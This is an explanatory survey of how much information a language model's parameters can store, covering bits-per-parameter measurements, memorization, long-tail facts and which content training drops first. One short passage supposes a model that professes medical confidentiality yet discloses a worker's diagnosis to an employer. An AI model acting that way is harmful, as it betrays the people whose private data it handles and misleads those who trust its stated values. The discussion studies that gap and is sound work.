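# What capacity limits decide about which knowledge and values a language model retains

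## What does it mean for a model to run out of room?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it forms the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Developers choose the number of parameters before training, and each one takes up a fixed amount of memory, so the parameters can hold only a limited amount of information about the training text. This limit, measured in bits, is the model's capacity.

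Training text usually takes up far more space than the parameters do. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. The text is roughly two hundred times the size of the model. Much of it repeats itself or follows rules of grammar, which take little space to store, so the ratio alone does not show that the model lost anything. The capacity limit also applies only to the parameters, so a chatbot that searches the web can use facts that its parameters lack.

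### How training sets the parameters

A model's parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model processes web pages, books and computer code. At each token, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The procedure doesn't label which sentences contain facts. If the model learns the capital of Peru, it does so because that makes "Lima" easier to predict.

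A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further on much smaller datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to sample requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the kinds that people rate highly more probable. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes these two methods and their offshoots as the dominant forms of alignment training, which aims to give a model intended values and behaviour. Later training generally changes the same parameters that pretraining set, so it can disturb what the model learned earlier even when the model has room to spare. This interference is easy to confuse with a shortage of capacity.

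Developers also shrink models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Pruning removes parameters or whole components from a trained model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

### Bits, entropy and code length

Capacity is measured in bits, a unit from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. A switch with two positions can store one bit, as Shannon and Weaver (1949) explain in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Three switches have eight combinations, so it takes 3 bits to pick out one of eight equally likely things. More generally, it takes −log₂ p bits to report an event of probability p. An event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

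Entropy is the average of this cost over everything that might happen. Shannon and Weaver take a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A good code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, so that common letters get short codes. The average cost is then

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter,

against 2 bits for a code that spends the same on every letter. The figure of 1.75 is also the entropy of the source, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and no code that lets the receiver recover the message exactly can do better on average. The number of bits that a particular message takes up under a particular code is its code length.

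Facts take up room in the same sense. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented biographies in which each birth date is drawn uniformly at random from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. That gives 67,200 possible dates, so a birth date takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A birth city from a list of 200 takes 7.6 bits, a university from 300 takes 8.2, a field of study from 100 takes 6.6 and an employer from 263 takes 8.0. Together, these five facts about a person take about 47 bits, not counting the name.

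The biographies also mention the city where each person works, which is always the city of their employer's headquarters. A model that holds the list of headquarters needs no extra bits to store these cities, however many people there are. The room a fact takes up depends on how hard it is to guess from everything else the model holds, so a long sentence may take up less room than a short one.

### Why lowering the loss is compression

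The formula for the loss is the formula for code length. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any program that predicts text into a program that compresses it. The sender encodes each token using the probabilities that the model assigns, and the receiver, who has a copy of the same model, runs it to decode the text. The code length of a text x₁, …, xₙ is then almost exactly

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

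which is the training loss added up over the tokens, with the logarithm in base 2. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that, before training, gives each of them the same probability. The token "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is" costs it log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. If training raises the probability of "Lima" to one half, the cost falls to 1 bit. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, draw the general conclusion that whatever lowers the loss on a text compresses that text further, and the reverse.

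The receiver needs the model as well as the code, and the model takes up space too. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, accordingly describe training as the writing of a two-part message. The first part is the model. The second is the text as the model encodes it, including whatever the model failed to capture. They then ask how short the second part can get if the first may be no longer than α bits:

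h(α) = the minimum of −log P(X) over all models P that a program of at most α bits can describe,

where X is the training text. This is an idealization. Nobody can compute h exactly, and real training need not find the best model of a given size. Still, it gives a usable sense to the question in the heading. A model has run out of room when it can capture one more thing about the text only by giving up something else.

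### Remembering an example and learning a pattern

Storing a random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, since each digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Other phone numbers don't help a model guess it, so the model needs all 33 bits to know the number, and it needs about 33,000 bits to know a thousand such numbers.

Addition is different because a short rule can replace a long list of answers. Listing the sums of all million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 would take more than ten million bits. The rule for adding digits and carrying takes far fewer, and it gives the right answer even for numbers that never appeared in training. Shannon and Weaver make the same point about the digits of pi. The digits look random, but a machine that prints them conveys no information, because a second machine can calculate the same digits.

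Morris and colleagues build their definitions on this contrast. Unintended memorization is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what knowing the general pattern would give. Generalization is the information it holds about the process that produced the data. To separate the two, they compare code lengths. They take a reference model that stands for the general pattern, and ask how many bits shorter an example x becomes when the trained model is available as well:

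unintended memorization of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model).

Suppose the training text contained the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. A reference model that can do arithmetic already predicts those digits, so the difference is close to zero even if the trained model reproduces them perfectly. The reference model can't predict the phone number, so the difference there can reach the full 33 bits.

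Most facts about the world fall somewhere between these cases, depending on the reference. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model trained on much more data. That model has learned the capital of Peru, so this measure counts the fact mostly as generalization. It would count a birth date from an invented biography as memorization. Researchers who report how much a model "memorizes" therefore need to say what they subtracted.

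Both kinds of information are stored in the same parameters. A parameter that occupies 8 bits of memory cannot hold more than 8 bits of information, so the total has a hard limit. The capacity researchers measure, in bits per parameter, is below that limit.

### The long tail

A few things come up constantly in text, but most hardly ever do. Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Mentions of people, places and facts follow a similar pattern. The table shows an idealized case with a million facts, where the fact at rank r appears 1,000,000 ÷ r times.

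| Rank of the fact | Appearances | Share of all appearances that go to this fact and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

The 1,000 most common facts account for half of all appearances, while 900,000 of the million facts, the long tail, appear fewer than ten times each. If every fact takes 16 bits to store, the tail holds 90 percent of the information but makes up only 16 percent of the appearances. A model could therefore predict most mentions of facts well while missing nearly all of the facts.

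Real counts are just as lopsided. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a family of models with openly available training data. Even Luxembourg is far from the tail. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) puts rarely mentioned people and places, specialist expertise, languages with little written material, and historical or cultural facts with a small presence online in the tail.

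An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording. A single pass through the training text can contain many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States a thousand times. Exposures are hard to count because text refers to the same thing by different names. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, use the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team also called "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses many of these mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city.

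### Why a model may lack a fact

When a model states something false as fact, which researchers call a hallucination, we can't tell the cause from the error alone. The model may have had no room for the fact. It may have had room but seen the fact too few times to learn it. Or it may have learned the fact but failed to retrieve it for that question.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, describe a way to detect retrieval failures. They give a model the passage in which a fact originally appeared, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If more than half of its gradable answers to either task are right, they count the fact as encoded. They count it as known only if the model can also recall it when the question is reworded or reversed. For example, a model may say that the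 band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. In that case the fact is already in the parameters, so adding more parameters is not the obvious remedy.

The test is better at showing that a fact is present than that it is absent, since a model might store a fact that neither task reveals. It also doesn't distinguish between lack of room and lack of exposure. To tell those apart, researchers have to vary the model's size while keeping the data the same, or vary the exposures while keeping the size the same. Even then, the two causes can be hard to separate, because extra repetition in a full model may help it retain one fact at the expense of another.

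### What "values" can mean

The word "values" needs similar care, because it can refer to what a model knows, says or does. For example, a model may know a lot about why patients care about medical confidentiality, what the law requires and how doctors in different countries regard it. This knowledge of what people value consists of facts like any others. If asked, the model may also say that it would keep a patient's secret. But when it is handling a clinic's email and an employer asks about a worker's diagnosis, it may or may not disclose the diagnosis.

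None of these guarantees the others. A model could describe confidentiality accurately, profess it and then send the diagnosis. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows terms from economics for part of this distinction: a model's stated preferences are the general principles it reports, and its revealed preferences are those an observer infers from its decisions in particular situations. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) calls a mismatch between the two a value–action gap, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) cautions that understanding a value does not straightforwardly lead to acting on it. In what follows, a model's values are its stable tendencies to prefer some actions or outcomes, as shown by its choices. Ethics questionnaires mostly don't measure these tendencies.

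### Questions that follow from a fixed budget

If a model's capacity is finite, we should be able to measure it and find out what training leaves out when the text contains more than the model can hold. Many facts appear only rarely in the text, and these are the obvious candidates. But rarity is a poor guide to importance, and some facts that bear on safety appear in very few documents. It is also unclear how well a rule that holds for invented biographies applies to models trained on the web, where facts overlap and a model can often infer one from another.

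Shrinking a trained model reduces its capacity after that capacity is already in use, and what the model loses may differ from what it would have lacked had it been small from the start. Developers sometimes want a model to lose particular information, such as instructions for making a weapon. They then need to know whether the information is gone from the parameters or is only harder to retrieve.

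The effect of capacity limits is least certain for values. Knowledge about values takes up room like other knowledge, but it is not obvious how many bits a disposition to act on them needs, or whether that disposition competes with facts for space. If a model loses such a disposition in later training, the cause could be lack of room or interference between training stages.

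## How many bits can a model store?

To measure capacity, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. They can't use ordinary text, because nobody knows how many bits a web page holds beyond what a good model could have guessed. Instead, they generate datasets at random, train models of several sizes on increasing amounts of data, and look for the point at which the number of bits stored stops rising. Later work relies mostly on two such measurements of capacity, about 2 bits per parameter and about 3.6.

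### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the lower figure with the invented biographies described earlier. Each person's five random facts and randomly chosen pronoun come to 47.6 bits. There are 160 million possible names, so learning which million of them occur in a dataset of a million people adds about log₂ 160, or 7.3, bits per person. The whole dataset therefore holds about 55 million bits.

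Allen-Zhu and Li give a model partial credit for facts it only partly knows. They add up the loss only on the words that state the facts. If the model gives the correct birth date a probability of one half, encoding the date using the model's predictions still takes 1 bit, so the model gets credit for 15 of the 16 bits. They also prove that the model's parameters must contain at least about as many bits as it gets credit for. The proof requires the facts to be random, because with a fixed dataset, a designer could write the facts into the program itself and leave the parameters empty.

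The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on sets of 10,000 to 10 million biographies. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, they stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their peak, and none exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 30 million parameters would be enough for a million biographies. The balance between depth and width made little difference. Even removing the feed-forward layers, where many researchers had located factual knowledge, did not lower capacity.

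With only 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. This shortfall comes from too little training, since the same parameters can hold twice as much. The model's design also starts to matter at this point, with models built like LLaMA and Mistral storing up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train.

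Stored bits are useful only if the model can retrieve them. To test retrieval, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could use most of what they had stored, though accuracy dropped by a factor of 1.2 in models right at the limit. Retrieval also depended on varied wording in the training data. When each biography always appeared in the same words, the models stored almost as many bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li had already shown in earlier work that models trained this way can answer almost no questions about the people.

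A model's storage capacity depends on all its parameters, including those it seldom uses. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token. Its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100.

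Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Quantizing the models to 8 bits afterwards barely reduced the amount they could store, even when they were filled to the limit, so an 8-bit parameter can hold 2 bits of facts, a quarter of its physical maximum. Quantizing to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Low-quality data had a much larger effect. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored up to 20 times less useful information than they did without this junk. After 1,000 exposures, they came within a factor of 1.3 of models trained for 100 exposures without junk. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. When every useful biography began with a special marker, much as a web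 page might begin with the name of its site, the loss fell from 20-fold to 2-fold.

The models learned a negligible amount of the junk, so it took up little of their capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning of the useful facts. A model can therefore seem short of capacity when it still has plenty left.

Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. That model would be 14 times as large as the largest one in their main experiments. The estimate also assumes that training presents each fact about a thousand times, and most rare facts appear far less often.

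### Random strings

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2026) estimates that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, unchanged from the paper's 2025 version. To measure this, Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, so that nothing a model learns about one string helps it predict another. Each string has 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without any memorization, encoding a string takes log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, per token, for a total of 704 bits.

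This makes unintended memorization easy to compute. The natural reference model here gives every token the same probability, so

unintended memorization of x = 704 − code length of x under the trained model.

A string that the model can recite perfectly counts as 704 bits, and one that it has shortened to 300 bits counts as 404. Morris and colleagues add these up over the whole dataset. As they add strings, the total at first rises in step with the data and then levels off, and they take the highest level as the capacity. One of their models has 6.86 million parameters and levels off at 25.1 million bits:

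25.1 million bits ÷ 6.86 million parameters = 3.66 bits per parameter.

That is as much information as about 35,700 complete strings contain.

On average, the models stored 3.51 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the memory therefore increased capacity by 9 percent. Most of the extra bits store nothing about the data, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can be reduced from 16 bits per parameter to 8 without losing facts.

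At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section could hold 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Real text is far more predictable than random strings, and the next section covers what happens to memorization once a model trained on real text reaches capacity.

### Why the two figures differ

Reciting a string is a simpler task than knowing a fact. The tokens of a random string always come in the same order, so the model only has to continue the sequence. In the biographies, the wording and the order of the sentences change each time, and the model has to connect a name with each fact separately. It also has to learn some English, but this seems to take up little capacity, since capacity fell only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write the biographies in more natural and varied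 prose.

Allen-Zhu and Li count only what the model knows about names and facts, while Morris and colleagues count every bit saved on any token. The biographies are the better guide to how many facts a model can hold, but the random strings are closer to the case of a model that might recite a password or a private document.

The number of exposures does not seem to be a further reason for the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li stop at 1,000 exposures per fact, and since going from 100 to 1,000 doubled their figure for biographies, further training might bring it closer to 3.6. Morris and colleagues fix the number of training steps, so their models see each string many times in a small dataset and fewer times in a large one. But in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and still got no more than about 2.4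 bits per parameter from models built like GPT-2. Their models differ from Allen-Zhu and Li's in other ways, so the comparison is not exact.

Neither figure is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), with random labels in place of random strings. The amount stored still rises roughly linearly with the number of parameters, but at 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of 3.6.

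The method can also give a reading that is far too low. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. On one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero. Pretraining had made the model assign higher probability to ordinary language, so each random string at first took 1,068 bits to encode, more than the 704 needed when all possible tokens are treated as equally likely. Training lowered this to about 840 bits for unseen strings, as the adapter learned what random tokens look like in general. The formula counts only reductions below 704 bits, and no training string got that low within the 16,000 steps allowed. The paper therefore treats its capacity figures as lower bounds.

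Nonetheless, 2 to 4 bits per parameter has become a common rule of thumb. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it as a theoretical basis for estimating the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they store.

### Does capacity grow exponentially with width?

Basareh and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Each fact in their datasets is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A dataset has n entities and three relations, and for every subject and relation they draw the object at random from the n entities. It therefore contains N = 3n facts, each worth log₂ n bits. For each dataset, they look for the narrowest single-layer model that gets every fact right. The width, d, is the number of values the model uses to represent a token.

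Over datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest sufficient width followed

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

When the number of facts N is large, doubling it takes only about two more units of width d, which means the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width. The layer has 12d² + 15d parameters, so its size also grows far more slowly than the number of facts.

This looks incompatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter until one counts the embedding table. That table holds a list of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each entity in these experiments is a token of its own, so every new entity adds a row to the table, and the formula for the layer leaves those rows out. Basareh and colleagues report both counts:

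| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter without the table | Bits per parameter with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 95% | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The last row shows why the parameter count has to include the embedding table. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. The layer has 4,617 parameters, which hold fewer than 150,000 bits even at 32 bits each, so it cannot store all the facts. The embedding table has another 316,000 parameters, and with these included, the model stores 2.18 bits per parameter.

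The ratio levels off because the size of the table and the information in the data grow at about the same rate. The table has n rows, and the width of each row grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The data contains 3n log₂ n bits of information.

In another experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but shrank the vocabulary from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45, and the layer grew from about 520 parameters to about 25,000 to make up for the smaller embedding table. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Capacity per parameter also changed little with depth. At a fixed width of 8, going from 1 layer to 16 raised the number of facts stored from 730 to 4,850, well short of a 16-fold increase, but every model in the series stored between 1.9 and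 2.4 bits per parameter once the table was included.

So the exponential law is a finding about width, and the capacity in bits agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found. Applying the law to a commercial language model would be a mistake, because such a model has a fixed vocabulary and has to spell most names with several tokens. Basareh and colleagues note that they have not tested whether the law holds when the embedding table has a fixed size.

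Their work does show how much the training procedure affects such measurements. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the models had to be much wider and did not benefit from regularities in the data. With a fuller search, datasets with symmetric relations (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A) needed narrower models than random datasets, because half of the facts follow from the other half. A measured capacity is what a particular training procedure achieved, and a better procedure might achieve more.

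### What theory says about the limit

A counting argument explains why capacity should be roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose a model must be able to store any assignment of K people to V cities. There are V^K such assignments, and each needs its own setting of the parameters. If there are W parameters of b bits each, they have 2^(bW) settings, so

bW ≥ K log₂ V.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states a version of this bound and shows that a feed-forward layer can come within a constant factor of it. A layer with W parameters can store on the order of W / log W facts. Each fact takes about log W bits, so the total number of bits stored is proportional to W.

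They prove this by building such a layer directly, without training. An input vector, which stands for a name, passes through two random matrices, and the layer multiplies the two results together number by number. This gives each name a distinctive pattern of m values. A third matrix is simply a sum over all facts, in which each fact contributes its answer multiplied by the pattern of its name. Researchers call such sums Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. If we look up a name, its own pattern matches strongly and brings out the right answer, while the other F − 1 facts add some noise. With vectors of length d pointing in random directions, the noise grows in proportion to

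√(F log F ÷ md).

The right answer scores highest as long as this stays below some constant. F log F can therefore grow in proportion to md, and so to the layer's parameter count, which is 3md.

In a full transformer, the attention layers, which gather information from earlier tokens, pass on a slightly distorted version of the name, so it is not enough for the right answer to score just above its competitors. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained feed-forward layers into a transformer and found that it answered reliably only when the right answer beat its competitors by a clear margin.

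For an even simpler memory, the exact limit is known. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, consider a single d × d matrix that has to link p random input vectors with p random output vectors, so that each input gives its own output the highest score. As d and p grow large, this is possible up to

p ln p = d² ÷ 2

and no further. Each link picks one of p outputs and so carries log₂ p bits. The total is then d² ÷ (2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits for each of the d² numbers in the matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the limit for a variant of the problem in which every input has its own set of competing outputs, and they report that Barnfield and colleagues have since proved it for the original problem.

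A plain Hebbian sum stores about 0.18 bits per number, only a quarter of the limit. It gives some links a much higher score than they need and others too low a score. The best matrix raises every correct score to just above the highest competing score, so it uses no capacity on raising scores that are already high enough. This is one reason training can store more than a simple formula.

The figure of 0.72 is not an upper limit for language models, because the input and output vectors in this problem are fixed, whereas a language model also trains its embeddings and has nonlinear layers. Capacity also approaches the limit slowly as the matrix grows, and at the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested, the matrices stored more than the formula predicts. These results explain the linear growth found in the experiments, but nobody has derived the constants of 2 or 3.6 from them.

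### How much is left for arbitrary facts

All of these experiments train models only, or almost only, on random data. A real model also has to learn grammar, arithmetic, programming languages and much more. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that the memory left for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than one would expect from the number of parameters.

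They define the budget for a set of facts as the mutual information between the facts and the trained parameters, that is, the number of bits that someone could learn about the facts by inspecting the parameters. They then ask what a model can do with such a budget if its only task is to tell true statements from plausible false ones. This takes much less memory than recitation. A random string of 15 letters contains 70 bits, but a model can recognize it with far fewer if it is allowed some mistakes. When true statements are rare among the plausible ones, and the model expresses its confidence as a probability and trains on the usual loss, the best use of b bits per fact is to give all the true statements the same high confidence and to give that confidence also to a fraction

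q = 2^(−b)

of the false ones. With 10 bits per fact, the model would wrongly accept about one false statement in a thousand. With 3 bits, it would accept one in eight. No confidence threshold can separate these errors from the facts, because both have the same score. A small budget thus leads to hallucination even if the training data contain no errors.

Guo and Li give two reasons why the budget should be small. First, training discourages memorization. Developers use regularization, a group of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely, and several theories of learning link good performance on new data to storing little about the training data. Second, specific facts compete with general rules for capacity. A rule of grammar improves predictions in almost every sentence, while a stranger's birth date improves them only in the few sentences that mention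 it. Training reduces the total loss, so it favors the rule.

These reasons have different consequences. If regularization is the cause, the model has unused capacity, and further training on the facts could fill it. Guo and Li expect such fine-tuning to help. If structured knowledge has taken the space, storing the facts requires displacing some of that knowledge or using a larger model.

Guo and Li's experiments only partly support the argument. Small transformers trained only to recognize 15,145 random strings stored about 2 bits per parameter. But when they trained adapters on a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognize 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers, the adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per adapter parameter. Guo and Li attribute this to the nature of adapters, which make small adjustments to an otherwise frozen model. However, the adapter in *How Much Can a LoRA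 Adapter Memorize?* stored 2.00 bits per parameter when it had to learn whole strings and the dataset was large enough. A likelier explanation is that recognizing 10,000 numbers didn't require storing more bits. Guo and Li's larger adapters had twice as many parameters as the smaller ones but stored only about a quarter more bits in total.

An adapter also starts from a model that has already learned grammar, so it can't show how pretraining divides a model's capacity between grammar and arbitrary facts such as birth dates. Guo and Li's claim that arbitrary facts get a small share is plausible because general patterns occur much more often, but they did not measure that share in a model trained on ordinary text.

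## When the data exceed capacity, what is dropped first?

Guo and Li expect a rule of grammar to displace a stranger's birth date because the rule lowers the loss more. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turn this comparison into a theory of what a model leaves out. They liken training to the knapsack problem, a puzzle about filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable goods. If the goods can be divided into any quantity, like flour or rice, the best solution is to pack them in order of value per unit of space until the bag is full. For a language model, the space is capacity and the value is the reduction in average loss.

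### A small knapsack

Suppose a training text contains grammar, 50 common facts and 1,000 rare facts, and each fact takes 10 bits to store. Storing a fact saves the model 10 bits each time the fact appears, so each stored bit saves one bit per appearance. Each bit used for grammar saves far more.

| Content | Bits needed to store all of it | Bits saved per million tokens | Bits saved per stored bit |
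|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 400 | 400,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 common facts, 200 appearances each | 500 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 rare facts, 2 appearances each | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |

To get the lowest possible loss, a model has to fill up from the top of this table:

| Capacity in bits | Grammar | Common facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | three quarters | 0 of 50 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 600 | all | 20 of 50 | 0 of 1,000 |
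| 1,000 | all | 50 of 50 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 2,000 | all | 50 of 50 | 110 of 1,000 |

The model with 600 bits could have held 60 rare facts, but it stores none, because each one would displace something worth at least a hundred times as much. Longer training doesn't change this, because a second pass through the text doubles the appearances of everything and the ranking stays the same.

### Where the threshold comes from

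Gu and colleagues start with a model that trains only on random facts, all equally frequent. Let p be the probability that a given fact comes up at any point in the text. One bit stored about a fact lowers the average loss by p, whichever fact it is. If the facts contain H bits in total and the model can hold M bits, then

loss = C + p × (H − M) as long as M is below H,

where C is the loss that would remain with unlimited capacity. Every extra bit of capacity lowers the loss by the same amount, so a model with twice the capacity can learn twice as many facts. This is the proportional growth that Allen-Zhu and Li found.

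Now let the facts make up a share r of the training text and let web pages make up the rest. A stored bit about a fact lowers the overall loss by only r × p. Web text competes for the same bit, and its value depends on how much the model has already learned. Loss on web text falls roughly as a power of model size, so Gu and colleagues write it as a constant plus A ÷ M^α, where A and α are positive numbers. The value of the next bit spent on web text is the slope of that curve:

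(1 − r) × αA ÷ M^(α+1).

In a small model, the web-text patterns still to be learned are valuable, so the next bit of capacity goes to web text. As the model grows, the remaining patterns become less valuable. Once the next pattern is worth less than rp, storing facts is a better use of capacity. All the facts are worth the same per bit, so they take up all further capacity until the model has stored every one. After that, any extra capacity goes to web text again.

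Gu and colleagues prove this for an ideal learner. Let M₀ be the capacity at which the two values are equal. Below M₀, the learner does no better on the facts than guessing, and above M₀ + H it has learned them all. If H is small compared with M₀, the learner picks up nearly all the facts within a narrow range of model sizes. For example, suppose the next bit of capacity would save 5 bits per million tokens if spent on web text, and each fact appears 4 times per million tokens, so that a bit spent on a fact would save 4. The model then stores none of the facts. With α = 0.283, which Gu and colleagues estimated from real web text, the saving from the next bit spent on web text falls to 4 in a model only 19 percent larger, and any capacity beyond that goes to the facts.

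The same calculation gives the threshold frequency, the share of training data a fact must reach before a model of a given size learns it. A fact's share of the whole mixture is rp. If web text makes up nearly all of the mixture, setting the two values equal gives

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1).

With α = 0.283, a model with ten times the capacity can learn facts that are 10^1.283, or about 19, times rarer.

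### Biographies mixed with web text

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained models built like Pythia, an open family of language models. To check a fact, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence about a person's birthplace, for instance, and accepted only an exact match. A random guess is right 0.44 percent of the time. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, gave these results, averaged over three runs:

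| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The facts in these biographies come to about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 140 million bits, about nine times as many. Accuracy changed even more sharply in models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, rising from chance level at a share of 30 percent to about 80 percent at a share of 40 percent. When Gu and colleagues fixed the share and varied the size of the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy similarly stayed near zero up to some size and then climbed quickly past 60 percent.

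To test whether the models below the threshold needed more exposures to the biographies, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20 percent and trained for much longer, until the 70-million-parameter model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the 410-million-parameter model about 200 times. Both still recalled almost nothing. Without web text, 1,000 exposures were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's models to reach their full capacity.

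Still, a finite experiment can't distinguish a model that will never learn from one that learns extremely slowly. Gu and colleagues measured how long the smaller model took to reach 40 percent accuracy. When biographies made up more than about 40 percent of the text, halving their share roughly doubled the training time. Below that share, the time grew much faster. At 25 percent, training took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted. This slowdown may not come from a lack of capacity, since the slow learning in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk data did not.

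The replication in larger models strengthens this concern. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but to save computing time they trained these on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies. Ten thousand biographies contain less than half a million bits of facts, a tiny fraction of what a model with 6.9 billion parameters could hold, and a billion tokens of text can hardly fill the rest. Slow learning is the likelier cause of the threshold in these runs, so a threshold alone does not prove a capacity limit.

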